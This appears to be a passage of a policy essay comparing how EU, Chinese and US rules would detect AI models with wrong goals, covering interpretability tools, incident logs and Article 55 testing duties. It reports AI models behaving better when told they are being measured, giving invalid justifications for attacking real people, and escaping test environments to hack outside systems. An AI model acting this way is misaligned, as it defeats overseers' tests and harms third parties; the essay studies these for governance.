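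*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an assessor whose test looks like a test could see about a fifth of the real rate of misconduct.

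A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anyone who relied on its stated reasons would have taken the incident for an honest misunderstanding.

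### What reading a model's internals adds

The two lenders' formulas are identical, so inspecting them can't distinguish the lenders. Two language models, however, can behave alike and still differ internally. If one represents the grader when it decides to keep a promise and the other doesn't, someone who can read their internals might find the difference without waiting for them to act differently.

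*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the snapshot from the description alone. The two copies are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot.

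Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internals indicated that it was being tested but its text didn't mention this. In a benchmark where AI agents have to work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. Some succeeded without the model's training data, which was important to the human teams in 2025. But the tool's training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

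OpenAI researchers have used a different technique on models that went wrong after extra training. They compared a model's internal features before and after that training and picked out the ones whose activity differed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe this earlier work in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The technique requires an earlier version of the model and would be less helpful if the fault had been there from the start.

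In December 2026, Lindsey explained that Anthropic now wants such tools because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

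Interpretability can therefore produce evidence that a model has a wrong goal, but it can't yet rule one out. None of the standards in the previous sections requires a developer to look for such evidence. The US security memorandum's definition of "steerable" comes closest, because it concerns a model's internal behaviour.

### The standards applied to these cases

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight of AI into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Explanations for the people affected all come after a decision, when any harm has usually begun. Most earlier information goes to assessors, regulators or the organisation's staff.

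The table assumes that each system operates where the standard applies and that the language model does a job the standard covers, such as refusing loans or advising doctors.

| Standard | Fee lender | Health score that predicts cost | Reward-seeking language model | Who finds out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Reasons for one decision | Low past spending lowered the score | Which changes to the input would have changed the answer | The person affected, after the decision |
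| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The score's role in a refusal | The score's role, if a public health service used it | The model's role in a decision | The person affected, after the decision |
| EU AI Act, documentation and logs | The training target | The training target | The intended objective and a record of events | The provider, before sale; authorities, when they ask |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An explanation with no specified content | The same | The same | The person affected, after the decision |
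| China's financial standard | The documented objective function | Not covered | The documented objective and any sudden change in outputs | The assessor or bank, before and during use |
| China's generative AI standard, GB/T 45654 | Not covered | Not covered | Harmful answers to test questions, and possibly a backdoor | The company and assessors, before release and in later checks |
| US Regulation B | Principal reasons for a refusal | Not covered | Principal reasons for a refusal | The refused applicant, after the decision |
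| US guidance on model risk | The target, and how predictions compare with results | Not covered | Not covered | The bank's reviewers, before and during use |
| US defence policy | Not covered | Not covered | Unintended behaviour in realistic tests | Testers and senior officials, before use |
| US medical device review | Not covered | How well it predicts cost, if the FDA regulates it at all | How well it performs its medical task | The FDA, before sale |

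The fee lender is the easiest of the three to catch, because several standards require someone to write down what the model is for. The health score would pass most of these checks unless a reviewer questioned its target. The reward-seeking model's documents would describe the objective its developers intended, so only its behaviour or internals could reveal that it was pursuing a different one.

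Some systems fall outside almost every row. The lender's agent from the first section, which closed complaints without answering them, makes no credit decisions, so Regulation B doesn't cover it. Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list complaint handling as a high-risk use. GB/T 45654 covers services offered to the public and probably wouldn't apply to an internal tool. The US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

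### The parts that could help

Outcomes analysis is the most promising check in the financial rules, but reviewers have to choose the right outcome to measure. If the fee lender's reviewers compared predicted fees with actual fees, the model would look accurate. They would have to count the borrowers who ended up in difficulty. Similarly, the hospital would have found no problem by comparing predicted costs with actual costs. The US guidance leaves the choice of outcome to the bank, which may already have picked the wrong target for the model.

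Disclosing the objective function works well when a model's target is a column in a table of past cases. The standards would be more useful if they also required the developer to justify the target, as the bias checklist does for health care. For language models, a description of how the grader assigns scores would be more informative than a statement of what the developer hopes the model will do. An auditor could then look for cases where the scoring conflicts with the developer's intentions, since those cases make reward-seeking visible.

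US defence policy requires realistic tests and an analysis of unexpected behaviour, which are better suited to finding hidden goals than a bank of obvious test questions. The tests would have to be realistic enough that the model behaves as it would in actual use. Testers could also vary what the model is told about the test, as peralice did, and treat a large change in behaviour as a warning.

Logs help after something has gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million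 of them more closely, and found no others of similar severity.

The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, so a deployer that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed would no longer have had those from January. Few deployers could review millions of transcripts, and the reviewer in this case was itself a model from the same family.

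### What many explanations can show together

Even if a single explanation letter reveals little, regulators and consumer groups can compare a few hundred from the same lender and may find a rule that no applicant could have spotted alone.

Suppose a consumer group collects letters from the lender that secretly subtracts 30 points from people with both a low income and a high debt. The letters state how long each applicant would have needed to stay at their address. The group uses the income and debt figures in the letters to predict that number of months. Its predictions are right for most people, but those with both a low income and a high debt consistently need 60 months more than predicted. Each month at an address is worth half a point, so the extra 60 months reveal a penalty of exactly 30 points.

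Pooling the explanations could also have exposed the flaw in the health score. An analyst with all of them could have checked whether low past spending was the main reason for a low score much more often among Black patients than among equally sick white patients. But that check would also have required each patient's race and medical history, and with those it is easier to compare the scores directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

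This is a strong argument for keeping individual rights to explanation, and for letting people share the explanations they receive. Sharing works best when explanations are specific and in a common form. US notices that list "income, debt, length of residence" would be much less useful than the same number of European counterfactuals. The lender also limits what people can learn this way, because it chooses what to send. If the fee lender always sends the counterfactual about income, a thousand letters will contain no sign that it prefers people with debts.

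Numbers matter even more for language models, because a single run is weak evidence. At the rates peralice measured, Fable 5.2 would avoid the shortcut in 66% of ordinary runs and 93% of runs where it was told about the measurement, so one honest run is likely in either case. An investigator who did 100 runs of each kind would easily see the difference, with 34 shortcuts expected in the ordinary runs and 7 in the others.

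But those 200 runs are informative because someone varied the conditions. More explanations from the same conditions would only make the investigator surer of what the model does there. With the two lenders that use the same formula, the investigator could work out every weight from four well-chosen applicants, but a million more applicants would not show which lender wanted the late fees.

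## Rules that test a model's behaviour instead of asking for reasons

Laws in the EU, California and New York address misaligned behaviour directly. They require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to look for dangerous behaviour, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents. The companies don't have to give anyone reasons for a decision under these laws.

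### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the Article 55 duties in place.

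The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused.

A provider that follows the Code must always assess four risks:

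- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"

China's AI Safety Governance Framework also addresses loss of control, but it isn't binding.

The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are the things it tends to do. A provider must consider propensities such as misalignment with human intent, disregard for the law, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. The Code also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, so the provider must take it into account but doesn't have to be able to explain the model.

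### What the provider has to test

The provider must include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. It must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, which under the Code includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Test results should be a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and the provider can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.

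Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. They need adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity and to a version with few safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

A provider can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To meet the second exception, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known difference in its propensities that would materially increase the risk. A hidden objective is by definition not a known difference, so a model with one could qualify for this exception and miss the outside tests most likely to find it.

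The provider also decides what counts as an acceptable risk. It must define levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities and may add its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A provider could therefore base its limit for loss of control entirely on whether a model can evade oversight. This is reasonable for weak models, because a model that can't evade oversight is fairly safe whatever its goals. Once a model can evade oversight, safety depends on its propensities and on the provider's safeguards.

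### What the AI Office receives

By the time a model goes on the market, the provider must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report containing

- a specification of how it intends the model to behave,
- the results of the relevant tests and how it scored them,
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test,
- any available reports from outside evaluators, and
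- its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

This is more useful than the technical documentation for high-risk systems for finding a wrong goal, because the AI Office can compare the intended behaviour with what the model did in tests.

Five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is

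$$1-0.99^5\approx 0.05$$

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and the provider must include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk. But the provider first has to notice the run and recognise that it matters.

After a serious incident, the provider must analyse the root cause and describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs. This is close to a local explanation, but the provider owes it to the authorities, not the victim. The provider must submit its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must keep its records for at least five years, while deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs for six months.

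### The first use of the EU's powers

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, if the provider's information is insufficient.

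The first cases arose just before these powers began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.

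The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. In a speech quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the questions cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

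Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced a fine or ordered anyone to withdraw a model, but a spokesman said in September that it could recall one in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

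The companies can plausibly argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code supports this view because its risk-management provisions apply throughout development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the companies are right, the Act would largely not apply to a dangerous model during the tests meant to find out whether it is dangerous.

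The AI Office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 more to monitor companies.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

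The framework that SB 53 requires developers to publish must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill, and partly for this reason Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes it as weakened by industry lobbying.

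Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

These conditions exclude much misaligned behaviour. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the bill but asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

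The public can read the frameworks and model reports, but not the filings about incidents and internal use, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act is due to apply from January 2027, so developers have not yet had to file anything under it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a similar one in Illinois.

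| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Outside testing | Normally required | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not required |

An act of Congress or a successful lawsuit could still override the state laws, though an executive order can't. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argued that California's choices in implementing it would affect AI governance elsewhere.

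### What one developer disclosed

Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that outsiders can check little of what a developer discloses. One example is the finding that the model's awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

An outsider can't reproduce that figure without the transcripts, the model's internals, and Anthropic's criteria for linking awareness to a choice. The figure also doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better. If it did, the other test results overstate how well the model behaves without that awareness.

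AISI's pre-release test of the model is independent evidence that the model often suspects it is being tested, but not that this suspicion changes its behaviour. The most reproducible evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is peralice's small experiment on the related Claude Fable 5.2, because anyone with access to that model can repeat it.

### What the person affected receives

Suppose the example lender's complaints agent runs on one of these models. The model's provider must test for misalignment in conditions that match the model's expected use, but it can't test every lender's instructions. If the agent closes complaints without answering them, the provider probably won't find out, and the failure is unlikely to count as a serious incident under the Code or SB 53.

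If such a model refuses someone a loan, these rules give the applicant only access to published summaries. The Code requires the provider to publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The applicant might learn from a summary that the model rarely deceives its testers, but would not learn why it refused the loan.

### Whether to require interpretability evidence

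None of these rules requires a developer to examine a model's internals for signs of a wrong goal. The Code comes closest by listing access to internal activity among the things evaluators may need.

The case for requiring developers to examine a model's internals is that this may reveal a wrong goal that behavioural tests miss, especially if the model detects that it is being tested. Without a requirement, a developer under commercial pressure could skip this work or publish only the reassuring results.

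The case against mandatory interpretability checks is that nobody knows what result should count as a pass. Anthropic's own interpretability team doesn't consider its tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A mandatory check could become a formality, like the explanation methods in China's financial standard, and might encourage developers to train models until the tools find nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it was too early to mandate such checks, but that governments could require developers to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

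Disclosure would be more informative if developers also measured how often their tools work. They could plant wrong goals in copies of a model, as Marks and colleagues did, and ask auditors who don't know which copies have them to investigate. Suppose the auditors detect 60% of the planted goals and raise a false alarm on 10% of the normal copies. If there was a 10% chance that the real model had a wrong goal, then after an audit that finds nothing the chance is

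$$\frac{0.1\times 0.4}{0.1\times 0.4+0.9\times 0.9}\approx 0.047$$

The audit would roughly halve the risk, which is useful but not enough to justify relying on the model. If the auditors did raise an alarm, the chance of a wrong goal would rise to 40%, which would be a good reason to delay the release and investigate. Goals that arise naturally in training may be harder to find than planted ones, so the real detection rate could be below 60%.

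Requiring companies to report these rates would be reasonable now, at least for the few that train the most capable models. A pass mark should come only after outside evaluators can reproduce the results.
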